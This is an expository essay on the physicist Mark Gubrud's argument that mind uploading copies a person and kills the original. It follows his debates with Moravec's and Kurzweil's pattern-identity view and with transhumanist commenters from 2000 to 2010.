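# Mark Gubrud's critique of mind uploading and transhumanism

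## Gubrud and the idea of mind uploading he attacked

Mark Gubrud, a physicist and arms-control writer, argued from about 2000 to 2010 that "uploading" a human mind would make a copy of the person and kill the original. Uploading is the proposed transfer of a person's mind from the brain to a computer or a newly made brain. Its supporters were mostly transhumanists, who favour using technology to go beyond human physical and mental limits. In *Why Transhumanism Won't Work*, a June 2010 essay for a blog of the journal The New Atlantis, Gubrud added that transhumanists make the same mistake about humanity as a whole.

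Gubrud came to the subject from laboratory physics and the study of weapons. His contributor page at The New Atlantis, *Mark Gubrud*, describes him as an experimental physicist with a doctorate in low-temperature and nanoscale physics from the University of Maryland, who has taught at the University of North Carolina. He finished the doctorate in 2010, according to ASU College of Law (2013), so most of his writing against uploading predates it. By 2013 he was at Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, where his work dealt with robotic and space weapons, according to a second notice from ASU College of Law. He also belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control.

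Gubrud wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security* for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology in November 1997. He used "advanced artificial general intelligence", a phrase now common across the AI industry, for systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in nearly any industrial or military task, whether or not they are conscious. He feared that such systems, or factories built from self-copying molecular machines, would make an arms race more dangerous. Production would grow by doubling, so a country that started one cycle late would face a rival with roughly twice as many weapons. Each rival would have reason to build first and, once opposing forces stood close together at sea and in space, to strike first. Gubrud concluded that deterrence would stop working and that states would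 need a single integrated security system.

The paper contains some of the background to uploading, though uploading is not its subject. Gubrud cited the roboticist Hans Moravec for the forecast that computers would overtake brains, cost for cost, within a few decades. He also reported, without endorsing it, an argument that people must take on some post-human form to escape domination by cleverer machines. Moravec had a detailed proposal for how they might do this.

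### Moravec's robot surgeon

Moravec, who directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, set out the calculation behind his forecast in *After Life* (1989), an article he adapted from his book *Mind Children* (1988). The retina sends the brain about a million signals ten times a second, and a computer of the time needed at least 100 instructions to reproduce each one, or a billion instructions per second in total. The whole brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume, so Moravec multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise and got 10 trillion instructions per second. At the rate computing was getting cheaper, a supercomputer would reach that figure in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty.

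Hans Moravec welcomed ultra-intelligent machines but disliked the thought of humans only watching them. He wrote that a very long life would lose much of its point if people spent it "staring stupidly at our ultra-intelligent machines" while the machines explained their discoveries in baby talk. He thought genetic engineering would not help enough, because an improved human would still be made of protein and would still think with neurons that switch less than a thousand times a second, compared with billions for computer components. Putting a living brain into a robot body would solve most of the physical problems but would not increase the brain's fixed intelligence, so he asked whether the mind could leave the brain.

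*Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986) gives his earlier account of how it might do so. The patient is awake in an operating room, with a numbed skull, next to a computer with no program to run. A robot surgeon opens the skull and selects a clump of about 100 neurons near the surface. Its instruments map the clump's structure and chemistry without damaging it, and the surgeon writes a program that models the clump's behavior. The program starts running on a small part of the computer. Fine connections feed it the same inputs the living neurons receive, so the patient and surgeon can check its accuracy.

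The patient then tests the simulation. The surgeon places tiny relays between the clump and the rest of the brain and hands the patient a button. While the patient holds it down, the simulation replaces the living cells in the circuit. "There should be no difference", Moravec writes. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the new connection permanent, removes the now idle neurons and moves on to the neighbouring clump.

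The version in *Mind Children*, which *After Life* reproduces, replaces the brain in layers instead of clumps. The surgeon's hand, covered in microscopic machinery, rests directly on the brain. Electrodes in the hand override the signals of nearby neurons with the output of the simulation. The replaced tissue still receives inputs and reacts to them, but its output has no effect, and tiny manipulators cut the cells out and pass them to a suction device. The hand sinks a fraction of a millimetre and repeats the process until the skull is empty and the hand lies deep in the brainstem. Moravec tells the reader that your mind is now in the machine, though "you have not lost consciousness, or even your train of thought." When the surgeon lifts out the hand, the old body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of quiet and dark, the patient opens a new pair of eyes in a new body.

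This is gradual replacement, in which a person is uploaded by swapping neurons for artificial equivalents a few at a time while the person stays awake. The button and the small steps make the scenario persuasive. The patient approves every exchange, no single exchange seems large enough to kill anyone, and the patient never reports a gap during the operation.

Moravec thought the slow method was unnecessary. "For the squeamish", the 1986 essay offers a version in which a machine scans the entire brain at once, without surgery, and builds "a new you". This is a form of scan-and-copy, which builds a working copy of the brain from a map of it. Most such proposals destroy the brain in the process, but Moravec's leaves the old body intact, and he adds in brackets, "please dispose of properly". He also imagined a computer, worn like a pair of glasses, that would study its owner for years and take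 over the owner's life at death. Another would tap the nerve fibres connecting the two halves of the brain, learn to think as the halves do, and gradually take over their work as they failed.

All the methods lead to the same advantages. A mind that runs as a program can think a thousand times faster, travel between planets as a laser signal, and return from a backup if its machine breaks. It can also merge memories with other minds. Moravec expected that people would eventually remember mostly other people's experiences, making "the very concept of you" fuzzy. In the very long run, he wrote, it would make no difference whether machines carried on the human heritage alone or together with uploaded humans, because competition would shape both into the same thing.

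### Pattern identity

Moravec saw that some readers would accept every technical step and still refuse the operation. He stated their objection this way: "If the copying process destroys the original then I have been killed." He called this position body identity, the view that a person can be preserved only through the continuity of the material that makes up their particular body.

Hans Moravec held a position he called pattern identity, which he repeated in *Mind Children*. He defined the essence of a person as "the pattern and the process going on in my head and body" and treated the machinery underneath as replaceable. He wrote, "If the process is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is mere jelly."

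Moravec gave the example of an author who types "I am not jelly", a sentence that then passes through a keyboard, a computer and a printing press into many books. He thought it most useful to say that there is still only one message, and that it survives until the last written version is gone and nobody can reconstruct it from memory. Likewise, he argued, a momentary copy of a person's state, on tape or in a second working body, does not make two persons.

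The word "process" complicates this, because a running copy has experiences of its own. Moravec worked through the consequences with an imaginary matter transmitter that scans a traveller, takes the body apart, and sends a description to a receiver, which builds a duplicate out of local atoms. If the transmitter is connected to two receivers, two people step out, and Moravec held that both are the traveller. In his view, nothing is lost if someone kills one of them at once, because the person lives on in the other, but killing one after they have lived separately for a year is the murder of a unique human being. Between these cases the loss grows with time, and Moravec declined to say exactly when one person becomes two. Anyone with a recent backup could therefore take some comfort in the face of death. He attributed any remaining fear to evolution, as a leftover from our "one-copy past".

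The case of the two receivers depends on numerical identity, the philosophers' term for being one and the same thing rather than exactly alike. Two new coins from the same mint may match in every detail, but they are still two coins, and their owner can spend one and keep the other. The travellers who leave the receivers are also exactly alike, but they stand in different places. Someone who accepts body identity counts two people and says that the original traveller is dead. Moravec counts two bodies but, for the first instant, one person.

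Dualism is the view that the mind or soul is distinct from the physical body, as in the belief that the soul goes to heaven while the body lies in the grave. Moravec began from the opposite assumption, that mind is entirely the result of interacting matter. But he granted that pattern identity has "clear dualistic implications", since a mind that can move between machines has an identity apart from any of them, and this explains the essay's title. He even imagined rewriting a simulated person's program so thoroughly that a single event in the old version became a scattered set of events in the new one. He thought the person would remain intact because "Soul is in the mathematical equivalence".

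### Kurzweil's restatement and forecast

The inventor Ray Kurzweil adopted pattern identity and brought it to a wider audience. In a passage Gubrud quotes, Kurzweil says our fundamental identity lies in "the pattern of matter and energy that we represent", not in any specific set of particles. He argues that the body constantly replaces its material, within weeks according to his *How Can We Possibly Tell If It's Conscious?* (2002), so what lasts must be the arrangement. He compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, a shape that persists even though the molecules change every instant.

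In the same essay, though, Kurzweil raised a difficulty that Moravec had treated as a misunderstanding, and he left it unsolved. Someone could scan and copy him while he slept. The copy would have all his memories, but Kurzweil would still be in bed, and he would object if told in the morning that nobody needed his old body any more. He reasoned that the copy is therefore not him, and that destroying the original would kill him. Gradual replacement has the same result, a new Kurzweil and no old one, so it must kill him too. But nature already replaces the material in his body all the time, and he does not think this kills him.

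Both men's proposals assume that a machine could have mental states. Functionalism allows this because it defines mental states by what they do, so different materials could have them. For a functionalist, pain is the state that injury causes and that makes its owner wince and pull away, and a silicon device with a state in that role would be in pain. The physicist Roger Penrose, who reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in February 1990, described a related, strictly computational view, usually known as strong AI. Its adherents believe that conscious perception arises from sufficiently elaborate computation, and that a brain, an electronic computer or "a system of cogs and wheels" could do the computing equally well. Penrose rejected this view and complained that Moravec took it almost for granted.

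Kurzweil defended a similar idea against the philosopher John Searle, who had remarked that nobody could push a pizza into a computer simulation of a stomach and expect it to be digested. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books in May 1999, Kurzweil replied that a properly designed artificial stomach would digest the pizza, and that he meant a "functionally equivalent" brain in this sense. Searle thought the phrase was ambiguous. He wrote that a pocket calculator is equivalent to him at producing answers to sums, but that this does not give it the conscious thoughts he has while doing them.

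Functionalism bears on whether the computer at the patient's side could have a mind, but it does not settle whose mind that would be. Someone could accept that the machine thinks and feels exactly as the patient did and still ask whether the patient is alive. Moravec answers that question with pattern identity.

Kurzweil gave dates for mind uploading in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). "We will be software, not hardware," he wrote, a line that Searle singled out in his review for The New York Review of Books. In a March 1999 interview for The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, Kurzweil said that by 2029 it would be possible to scan a brain, record every detail relevant to its information processing and re-create those processes in a computer, and that by 2040 this would be routine. He said the result would be the person, "or at least a very good copy".

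As Gubrud summarises it, the book predicted that humans would voluntarily merge with technology and that by 2100 there would be practically none of our kind left. The time line Kurzweil published a year later in *Merging Human and Machine* (2000) ends with some people still thinking with carbon-based neurons, though software humans vastly outnumber them. Brain implants are everywhere, even among people who have kept their neurons, and anyone without an implant can no longer converse meaningfully with those who have one.

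## Gubrud's argument, 2000 to 2010: uploading makes a copy and kills the person

Kurzweil's observation that the body keeps replacing its material came up early in Gubrud's own arguments with transhumanists. In March 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on artificial intelligence, told him that the atoms in a brain do not stay the same, so whatever "we" are, we are not the atoms. Gubrud answered him line by line on 29 March in *Good exchange with Eliezer* (2000), posted to the Extropians mailing list for early transhumanists.

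He accepted the fact about atoms ("Duh") but not the inference. He wrote that the word "we" already had many possible meanings. He thought it was plain that each of us exists at the present moment as a particular construction of atoms, and that each life continues unbroken from birth to death. In his view, problems arise only when somebody introduces copying machines.

The turnover of atoms rules out less than Yudkowsky supposed, because a person who is not a fixed set of atoms could still be a living body, which persists as its atoms are replaced. Gubrud gave this answer more clearly in 2010, when a commenter named Michael asked whether the soul moves from old proteins to new ones. Gubrud replied that we are the same people over time because each of us is a single body living a single life, and that there is "no deeper fact" behind personal identity. He later added that the brain replaces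 very few neurons after early childhood, and that a new cell has to start from scratch because the old cell's connections die with it. Ageing is a poor model for uploading because metabolism replaces atoms inside living cells, whereas uploading kills the cells.

Yudkowsky also proposed a version of Moravec's gradual replacement, in which a robotic interface connected to a computation elsewhere replaces each neuron. Because the person never loses consciousness, Yudkowsky asked whether the result would be unambiguously "you". Gubrud replied that people could say so, but that saying it would not make it unambiguous. He argued that the same procedure could make two copies at once, or a million. He asked whether "you" would automatically be the one left if someone then scrapped 999,999 of them, or whether you might be dead. He also asked whether you would be "flying around in the void without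 a body" if someone scrapped them all.

Duplicates did not bother Yudkowsky. He thought Gubrud was the one who believed in a mysterious spirit that nobody could copy. He traced the mistake to the case where a machine copies a brain without harming it. People then feel a strong pull to call the old atoms the real person, and they conclude that a destructive upload also makes only a copy. Yudkowsky argued that if two brains differ by much less than the brain's ordinary noise, neither has a better claim to be the real person, and each counts as both original and copy.

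Gubrud answered, "Yeah, except one is the original and the other is the copy". He thought the two claims were equal only because both were meaningless. Yudkowsky had accused him of believing in ghosts, and Gubrud now accused Yudkowsky of the same. He wrote that Yudkowsky used "identity" exactly as other people use "spirit", and asked what thing moves when an identity moves.

Yudkowsky and Gubrud were closer in their views than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky asked who said that personal identity had a definition independent of the observer. Gubrud granted that identity from birth to death is "clearly a construction", though one that works unambiguously until copying breaks it.

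Others joined in over the next few days. mjg223 (2000), in *Re*, argued that memory creates all sense of continuity, so that "in each moment we are the upload waking up". On this view, belief in some stronger kind of identity is what leads to dualism. More (2000), in *Re*, sided with Yudkowsky and recommended *Reasons and Persons* by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Max More, who was president of the Extropy Institute, objected to Gubrud's description of his ideas as "gibberish" from a "cult movement". He declined to argue further, but he made one change to Yudkowsky's position. Where copies exist, he would drop the word "identity" and speak of a person surviving in several new individuals.

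John Clark, another member of the list, told Gubrud to stop thinking of himself as a noun, because a person is an adjective modifying matter. Clark said the way to find out which copy is you is to ask them. Gubrud (2000), in *Re*, replied that both would claim to be the original person, which showed that the claims were false or meaningless. He added that he was a human being, made of matter, and neither a noun nor an adjective. Clark (2000), in *Re*, then challenged him to name one paradox. Clark said that all the copies would claim to be you and, five minutes later, would also say they were not one another, which he found strange but not contradictory.

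### "Bursting the Balloon" and a transhumanist ally

Three years later Gubrud took the argument to the transhumanists' own conference, presenting "Bursting the Balloon" at Transvision 2003. The World Transhumanist Association held the conference at Yale in late June, with a strong focus on life extension, according to Fight Aging!'s *Transvision 2003 in June* (2003). Nick Bostrom, a co-founder of the association, chaired Gubrud's session.

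In the passages he quoted from the paper in 2010, Gubrud argued against "identity transfer", his name for the claim that a person can move from one body to another by copying. He wrote that arguments for it "cannot be stated without invoking nonphysical entities" and lead to absurdities that only arbitrary rules can prevent. He traced the confusion to everyday speech, in which people say "my brain" and "my body" as if the owner were something other than the brain and body. He later called the paper a draft that he had not written to scholarly standards. The phrase "identity fallacy" does not appear in his 2000 messages or his 2010 essay.

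Gubrud also posted the paper to several mailing lists, where James Hughes, a lecturer at Trinity College and a president of the association, accused him of shooting a dead horse. Gubrud said he knew of nobody else making these arguments at the time. If Hughes meant that transhumanists had already given up on uploading, the Extropians thread is evidence against that claim, since More, Clark and Yudkowsky had all defended uploading there.

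By June 2010 a transhumanist, Patrick Hopkins, was making much the same case. Hopkins, a philosophy professor at Millsaps College in Mississippi, was due to give a talk called "Why Uploading Will Not Work" at the H+ Summit at Harvard, and Gubrud wrote his essay for the occasion. In his abstract, Hopkins says that uploading will not preserve personal identity. He argues that people who hope it will are treating the mind as "the functional equivalent of a soul", which is inconsistent with materialism, and that the language they use to defend uploading shows this.

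Hopkins told Gubrud that he "would love to be uploaded", so dislike of the idea cannot explain Hopkins's conclusion. Gubrud suspected that the movement's leaders had allowed such criticism because uploading sounded too strange for a mass audience, but he offered little evidence for this beyond the timing.

### Substitutes for the soul

Set out in order, the reasoning in Gubrud's 2010 essay and his comments beneath it runs like this:

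1. Any remotely plausible method of uploading takes a living brain apart and uses the data to build another object, such as a new brain or a programmed computer.
2. For the person to survive, something that is the person would have to move from the old brain to the new object.
3. The brain's matter does not move.
4. Information does not move either, except in a loose sense. "Information transfer" usually means that a physical agent measures one thing and makes related changes to another. Information never exists apart from matter or energy.
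5. "Pattern" and "process" therefore do not name anything physical that could make the journey. They do the work that the word "soul" used to do.
6. Nothing has carried the person across, so the person is dead and the new object is a copy.

Gubrud thought the stand-ins for the soul were easy to spot in the texts. Moravec defines "the essence of a person" as a pattern, which explains one stand-in with another, and then adds "process" as if "pattern" were not enough. "Is this some kind of trinity?" Gubrud asked. Kurzweil's phrase about the pattern "that we represent", taken literally, would make us representations of our true selves. Gubrud compared uploading to a voodoo priest capturing a soul and imprisoning it in a doll.

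Gubrud defined "soul" more carefully after the philosopher Phil Torres attacked the essay. In his reply beneath Torres (2010), *Why “Why Transhumanism Won’t Work” Won’t Work*, he wrote that two persons are the same person if they have the same soul. He called the soul "the token of true identity", an object that exists only in our minds. By this definition, anyone who thinks a person could survive in a different body believes in a soul. That makes Gubrud's charge easier to prove but less damaging, because he still has to show that the belief is wrong.

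The argument depends most on its second step, which Moravec would reject. In his example, a sentence typed by an author reaches many books, although no single object travels from the keyboard to all of them. Clark had made a related point against the fourth step. Clark wrote that nobody was talking about disembodied information, because the information would sit in a computer made of matter. Since one hydrogen atom is as good as another, Clark argued, the information is what makes the difference. A defender of uploading can therefore accept that information always needs matter and still believe that a person survives wherever the right information does.

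Gubrud compared uploading to reproducing an Old Master's painting as ink dots on paperboard. The print may be very good, but the painting has not moved into it, and burning the canvas would still destroy the painting. The disagreement is over whether a person is more like a message or a painting. In philosophical terms, according to Goldwater (2021) in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object and not a concrete particular. In that case, there could be as many instances of a person as there are copies of a book.

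### Two copies and one dead man

Gubrud's argument from multiple copies does not depend on word choice. He gave his clearest example of it in his 2010 reply to Michael. A man dies and has his head frozen. After 200 years someone takes the head apart and builds a new brain and body on its pattern, and the person who wakes believes he is the man who died. But the same data could produce a second copy after 201 years, and then a third. Gubrud asked what could justify the dying man's belief that he was about to take a nap and wake up after 200 years rather than 201.

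If the dead man, P, is numerically identical to both copies, A and B, then A must be identical to B. But A and B are two people who can shake hands, and A has already lived for a year that B missed. So P cannot be both of them.

A rule that P is only A, because A woke first, would make B's identity depend on whether a machine broke down a year before B existed. B came from the same data as A and has the same memories of dying, and under this rule B would have been P if the first reconstruction had failed. The rule is a good example of the "arbitrary rules" that Gubrud complained of in 2003.

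The remaining possibility is that P is neither A nor B. If so, A was not P during the first year either, when A was the only copy, because making B later could not change who A had been. The same reasoning applies to an upload that nobody ever duplicates. Gubrud had reached this conclusion in his second message to the Extropians list, where he said that the claims of two copies were false or meaningless and added, "Ditto if only one copy is made."

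Gubrud's argument would hold even if Moravec and Kurzweil had never used a word resembling "soul", and even if the scan left the original unharmed. He thought the scan would always harm the original because he saw no other way to map a brain in enough detail, but that was a prediction about engineering.

Clark's challenge to name a paradox now has a limited answer. If "they are all you" means numerical identity, a contradiction follows. Clark, like Moravec, could mean something looser, and More did so openly when he gave up the word "identity" for such cases. Walker took a similar route in *Personal Identity and Uploading* (2011). He accepted that uploading loses token identity, which is being the same individual, but argued that it saves type identity, which is being the same kind of individual, and that this may be worth the loss. The copies argument shows that More and Walker have to give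 up numerical identity, but it does not refute them. They would still have to persuade a dying person that what remains is enough.

Gubrud did not think it was. He told a commenter named Carl that once the data file exists, anyone could make copies from it and enslave, torture or completely isolate them. This would be terrible for the copies, but it would affect the original person no more than the suffering of strangers does. For the same reason, he could not see why any promise about how the file would be treated should persuade someone who did not want to die to have their brain taken apart.

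He was less consistent about what the copies case proves. He wrote to Michael that there "really just isn't any objective fact" about identity in such cases, and in 2000 he had preferred "meaningless" to "false". Yet he also said flatly that uploading kills you. These positions are consistent only if "kills you" describes what happens to the brain and the living body, and if death is nothing more than that. A believer in pattern identity would dispute the second condition.

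### What the patient would notice

Moravec's robot surgeon seems to avoid these difficulties, because the patient stays awake and agrees to every step. Gubrud admitted that the starting point sounds reasonable. Thousands of neurons die every day without our noticing, so we would not miss a few that had working replacements. Moravec concludes that "you should experience no difference".

Gubrud answered that a patient's failure to notice anything does not prove that the patient survived. If a bomb went off nearby and destroyed all your brain cells faster than neurons can signal, you would not notice that either. "Death does not require our ability to perceive it", he wrote, and people are not like the cartoon coyote who falls only when he sees that he has run off the cliff.

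The comparison with the bomb is inexact, because the bomb leaves nobody to question, whereas someone wakes from Moravec's operation and reports an unbroken train of thought. But that report does not show whether the patient survived, because a good copy would give the same one. A copy made from a single scan would remember its past just as clearly, even if the original were still alive.

Gubrud also objected to Moravec's statement that "you have not lost consciousness", which he called "powerful verbal magic". The statement suggests that consciousness is indivisible and must either stay or go. He argued that psychological experiments show that the brain puts together the mind's unity.

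In a later comment, Gubrud described gradual replacement in two ways. In the first, tiny robots learn to predict each neuron's behaviour, then swap its biological machinery for something more efficient. The patient feels nothing and within weeks has a brain running on the latest technology. In the second, the robots study each neuron and stealthily insert a replacement, "killing the cell". After a few weeks the whole brain is dead, and a machine in the skull takes over the patient's life. Gubrud said that both versions describe the same physical events. He meant this to discredit the cheerful version, but if the events are the same, the grim version needs a defence too. He argued that a brain consists of brain cells, and that killing all of them kills the brain.

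### A copy that thinks and feels

Gubrud wrote in 2010 that an upload would be conscious if signals passed through its network just as they had in the human brain. He reasoned that physics would require it to behave as the brain did, and that only consciousness could explain such behaviour. He thought "zombies", philosophers' imaginary beings that act exactly like people but experience nothing, made no sense. He never argued that a computer could not have a mind. He also told one defender of uploading that it was "feasible in principle, but only by means that kill you".

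This separates him from Searle and Penrose, who doubted that running the right program would be enough to produce a mind. Gubrud's argument would hold even if machines turned out to be conscious. His objection would still apply to an upload that talked like the dead person, remembered the same childhood and sincerely believed it had survived. When More appealed to functionalism in the comments, Gubrud granted that an upload could function as if it were the late human, but asked, "function for whose benefit?"

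## The 2010 debate with transhumanists over personal identity

Gubrud's essay drew 76 comments, many of them from transhumanists, and the argument continued under a rebuttal that Phil Torres published on 24 June 2010. Torres, who then wrote as Philippe Verdoux, accused Gubrud of "sciolism", or superficial learning, and advised him to talk to someone in the University of Maryland's philosophy department. Gubrud suggested that Torres take a course from him instead. Torres and several others also raised substantive objections, and Gubrud's answers to them vary a good deal in quality.

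### A letter made of dots

Torres complained that Gubrud conflated the question of what makes something a mind with the question of what makes someone the same person over time. Gubrud already held that an upload could be conscious without being the original person, so the complaint applies more to his wording than to his conclusion. He replied that it was the transhumanist writers he was criticising who confused the two questions, by switching between "your mind", "your consciousness" and "you".

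Torres also denied that a pattern is a soul under another name, using the example of a letter H made of red dots, which stand for neurons. If blue dots, standing for silicon, replace the red ones, the H remains because it depends only on the arrangement of the dots. Nothing ghostly has to travel from the red dots to the blue ones. Torres argued that if a self is a pattern of this sort, it could pass from a brain to a computer without a soul to carry it.

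Gubrud asked, "who is the reader?" He said that ink on paper counts as an H only for a person or machine that can recognise the letter, but a mind has to exist in itself. Torres answered that if everyone on Earth died at once, nobody could read the Hs, but they would not obviously stop existing. Gubrud thought this was silly. In his view, there are marks of ink, and eyes and scanners that recognise them, but no pure H apart from these.

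Torres has the stronger argument here. The dots are arranged the same way whether or not anyone knows the alphabet, and an arrangement of physical things is not a ghost. Gubrud could maintain his charge only by relying on his own broad definition of "soul", which covers anything supposed to carry identity from one body to another.

But the H example does not show that a person could survive a comparable change. Someone could print a blue H and leave the red one alone, and then there would be two. Torres used the example only to show what would follow if pattern identity were true, and thought the theory incomplete. Gubrud came close to this difficulty when he imagined replacing each neuron with two artificial ones working in parallel. He asked whether the one mind would then double while staying whole, but Torres did not address the question.

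The philosopher Eric Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, later gave a better version of the argument Gubrud was trying to make. As far as Olson can see, a pattern is something that many objects can share, as many flowers share a colour. Patterns never change. When people move chairs from a square into a circle, the chairs stop having one pattern and start having another, but the square pattern does not become circular. A person does change, for instance by falling asleep, so a person cannot be a pattern. At most, a person is a particular thing that has a pattern. Since that is true of every other object too, it gives no reason to think that a person could move to a computer.

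A side dispute about gold has the same gap. Torres had said that someone who believes everything is physical can still talk about essences, since chemists identify each element by one. Gubrud mocked the idea of extracting "pure 79-ness" from gold. Torres replied that having 79 protons in the nucleus is what makes something gold, and that giving another element this property would turn it into gold. Torres was right, and Gubrud more or less conceded. But this property doesn't determine which piece of gold something is, so a lump of lead turned into gold would not become the ring that somebody lost last year.

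Max More objected, "The uploading idea is not dualist, it's functionalist." He conceded that Moravec might really be a dualist, because in print and in conversation Moravec seemed to treat mathematical abstractions as the primary reality. But More thought that most other believers in uploading were functionalists, who accept that a person always needs some physical embodiment. Giulio Prisco, a transhumanist blogger, defended Moravec as a scientist who accepts that physical events produce minds. Moravec's remark about the "clear dualistic implications" of his view supports More's suspicion. Gubrud's charge of dualism therefore fits the author he relied on most, but he had aimed it at every advocate of uploading. More's functionalism does not settle whose mind the computer would have. More left the discussion without addressing this, saying that Gubrud did not want to learn the philosophy.

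### Prisco's toddler on the beach

Prisco began his own argument by comparing himself with the boy of seven he had been 45 years earlier, playing on a beach. He said that he had less than 1% of the boy's memories, different cells and quite a different personality, and that they were the same person "in the sense that I say so". Similarly, he said nobody could disprove the theory that he would cease to exist at night and someone else would wake in his bed, but he chose not to believe it because doing so would be masochism. He expected people to treat uploading the same way once it became common, and their worries about identity to disappear.

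Gubrud replied that the boy had survived, grown up and led one continuous life up to the present. He said the theory about sleep would be false unless somebody really came in the night, killed Prisco and took his bed. He also imagined a woman who arrives on Mars by teleporter, realises that the machine killed someone to make her, and goes mad. Prisco was not persuaded. He said that if physical continuity is the test, the boy is dead because his matter has gone, so identity needs a firmer basis, the continuity of a pattern.

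Prisco's figures weaken his argument, because a pattern that has kept less than 1% of its memories has hardly lasted better than the cells. In *Future Minds*, Schneider (2008) raises the same problem with an example from the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid. A general remembers capturing a flag as a young officer but has forgotten being flogged at school, which he still remembered as a young officer. If shared memory makes someone the same person, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general is not the boy. Defenders of pattern identity can instead require only a chain of overlapping memories from one year to the next. But a body also changes its matter a little at a time, so the same reply also defends biological continuity, and the example of the boy on the beach gives no reason to prefer patterns to bodies.

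Acceptance does no better as a test, since a copy would accept itself just as sincerely even with the original still alive.

The philosopher Mark Walker later turned the worry about sleep into a harder case. He imagined scientists discovering that aliens have been vaporising everyone each night and leaving exact replicas in the beds, to protect humanity from a deadly radiation. By Gubrud's standard, everyone on Earth would be less than a day old. Walker thinks most people would conclude that they had existed for years, and that nobody would disown their children or stop using their driving licence. He is probably right about how people would behave, but they could behave this way and still believe that somebody had died in the night, so their behaviour does not show that Gubrud is wrong.

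### Carl's charge of inconsistency

The commenter Carl thought Gubrud agreed with Derek Parfit that there are no facts about identity beyond the physical ones. If so, Carl reasoned, what matters to each person is which future beings they identify with. One person might care about whoever was left after severe amnesia as their own future self, and another might not. People might likewise differ about a computer that closely imitates their memories and personality. Carl saw nothing strange in saying "I will survive in that machine" if it only means "I have this kind of concern for it".

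Gubrud told him that he could identify with any number of objects, but the machine would still begin by taking his brain apart. Gubrud also warned that somebody might torture the copies. Carl replied that a similar argument would apply to old age, since people could spare themselves worry by treating their ailing future selves as strangers.

Carl then accused Gubrud of making two incompatible claims. One was that personal identity is something people project onto the world, with no further fact behind it. The other was that biological continuity is the one true account of it and should guide people's choices. Carl thought this left Gubrud with only his "naked personal intuition". Gubrud answered, "where did I make either?"

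Gubrud had come very close to making both claims. He had told another commenter that no deeper fact justifies our notion of personal identity, and had told Carl that whether a later object is the same as an earlier one is generally a question about "the subject who is regarding them". That is nearly Carl's first claim. In the same comment where he denied the charge, he called bodily continuity "clearly the source and the reference point" of the notion of personal identity, and he later told Jake Cannell, another defender of uploading, that there was "nothing more to it". He also used this account to guide choices, arguing that no promise about a data file should persuade anyone to give up their brain.

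The two claims can be reconciled up to a point. Humans invented national borders, but there is still a right answer about which country a town is in. Similarly, personal identity could be a human idea, defined as the continuous life of one body. Gubrud seems to have meant something like this. But he also said that the idea "breaks down" in hypothetical cases such as copying, and if it breaks down there, it cannot be used to show that an upload is a different person.

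That leaves Gubrud with the fact that uploading destroys the brain. Carl had never denied this, but he wanted to know why it should matter to someone who cared about the upload as a future self. Gubrud offered no argument in reply. A later commenter asked why biological continuity "MATTERS AT ALL", and Gubrud did not answer in the thread. Carl had the stronger case here, and this exchange weakens Gubrud's position more than anything Torres wrote.

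### How many neurons?

Cannell challenged Gubrud on gradual replacement. He agreed that Gubrud's two stories about tiny robots, one of an upgrade and one of cells killed one by one, described the same events. He added a third case, in which the body ordinarily replaces the molecules of its neurons over months. If all three are alike, he argued, either people die every few months or the robots kill nobody.

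Gubrud repeated that killing all the cells kills the brain. He had good reason to distinguish what the robots do from metabolism, because metabolism renews a cell that goes on living. But in his cheerful version, the robots replace the machinery inside each neuron. If they did this one molecule at a time, it would be hard to say when the cell died, so the same problem would arise for the cell as for the brain.

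Cannell also argued that if nobody could observe any difference after the procedure, the claim that a new person had taken over was untestable and useless. He was wrong, because numerical identity depends on history, and two things that are indistinguishable now can have different histories. Olson points out that a replica of the Rosetta Stone might match the original atom for atom, but the original would date from the second century BC and the replica from today.

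Cannell asked Gubrud where he would draw the line, and whether there was one. Gubrud said that people should find the line if it exists, and that they often have to draw one if it does not. He compared this to the Park Service building a guard rail where a trail crosses a slippery slope, and said, "Where do they put it? Somewhere." A commenter called doubtertom replied that engineers place guard rails according to standards of balance and safety, and asked what the standard for neurons was, but Gubrud did not offer one.

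A guard rail is a sensible answer for a legislator, who has to choose some voting age even though nobody matures overnight, but a poor one for a patient who wants to know whether she will be alive tomorrow. If there is a fact about whether she will survive, moving the guard rail will not change it. If her survival is only a matter of decision, a society of transhumanists could decide differently, which is close to what Carl and Prisco had been saying.

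The lack of a clear line between survival and replacement is a problem for both sides. Schneider used it against pattern identity by imagining a patient who has 1% of her neurons replaced at each visit to the doctor. After one visit, the patient is surely the same person. After the last, she is made of entirely new matter, like a teleported replica, which Schneider had already argued is not the original. No percentage in between could plausibly mark the change, so Schneider concluded that something is deeply wrong with pattern identity. But someone more certain that the patient survives each visit than that a replica is not the original could reverse the argument and conclude that she survives the full replacement too.

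Torres took a middle position, writing under the rebuttal that a scan would produce a numerically distinct copy, but that replacing neurons one at a time over a decade seemed to keep the same person. Torres reasoned that only the gradual replacement preserved continuity in space and time, a condition Torres credited to Schneider. Gubrud had said that he and Torres were basically in agreement, but they agreed only about scan-and-copy.

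In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2015) argue against this middle position. They assume that every method produces exactly the same artificial brain, and link gradual replacement to scan-and-copy through a third method, in which a master switch replaces all the neurons at once.

Wiley and Koene first compare the switch with scan-and-copy. The obvious difference is distance, since scan-and-copy may build the new brain across the room. But an artificial neuron cannot occupy the same spot as the cell it replaces, so it has to sit perhaps 10 to 100 microns away. Over a whole brain, these jumps add up to hundreds or even thousands of kilometres. They see no reason why a person should survive a jump of microns but not one of metres. They then compare the switch with gradual replacement, where the difference is speed. Replacing a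 brain in 100 days means replacing 10,000 neurons every second, and doing it in one day means replacing a million every second. They find no good answer to the question of what rate would be too fast for the person to survive, and they conclude that either gradual replacement and scan-and-copy both preserve the person or neither does.

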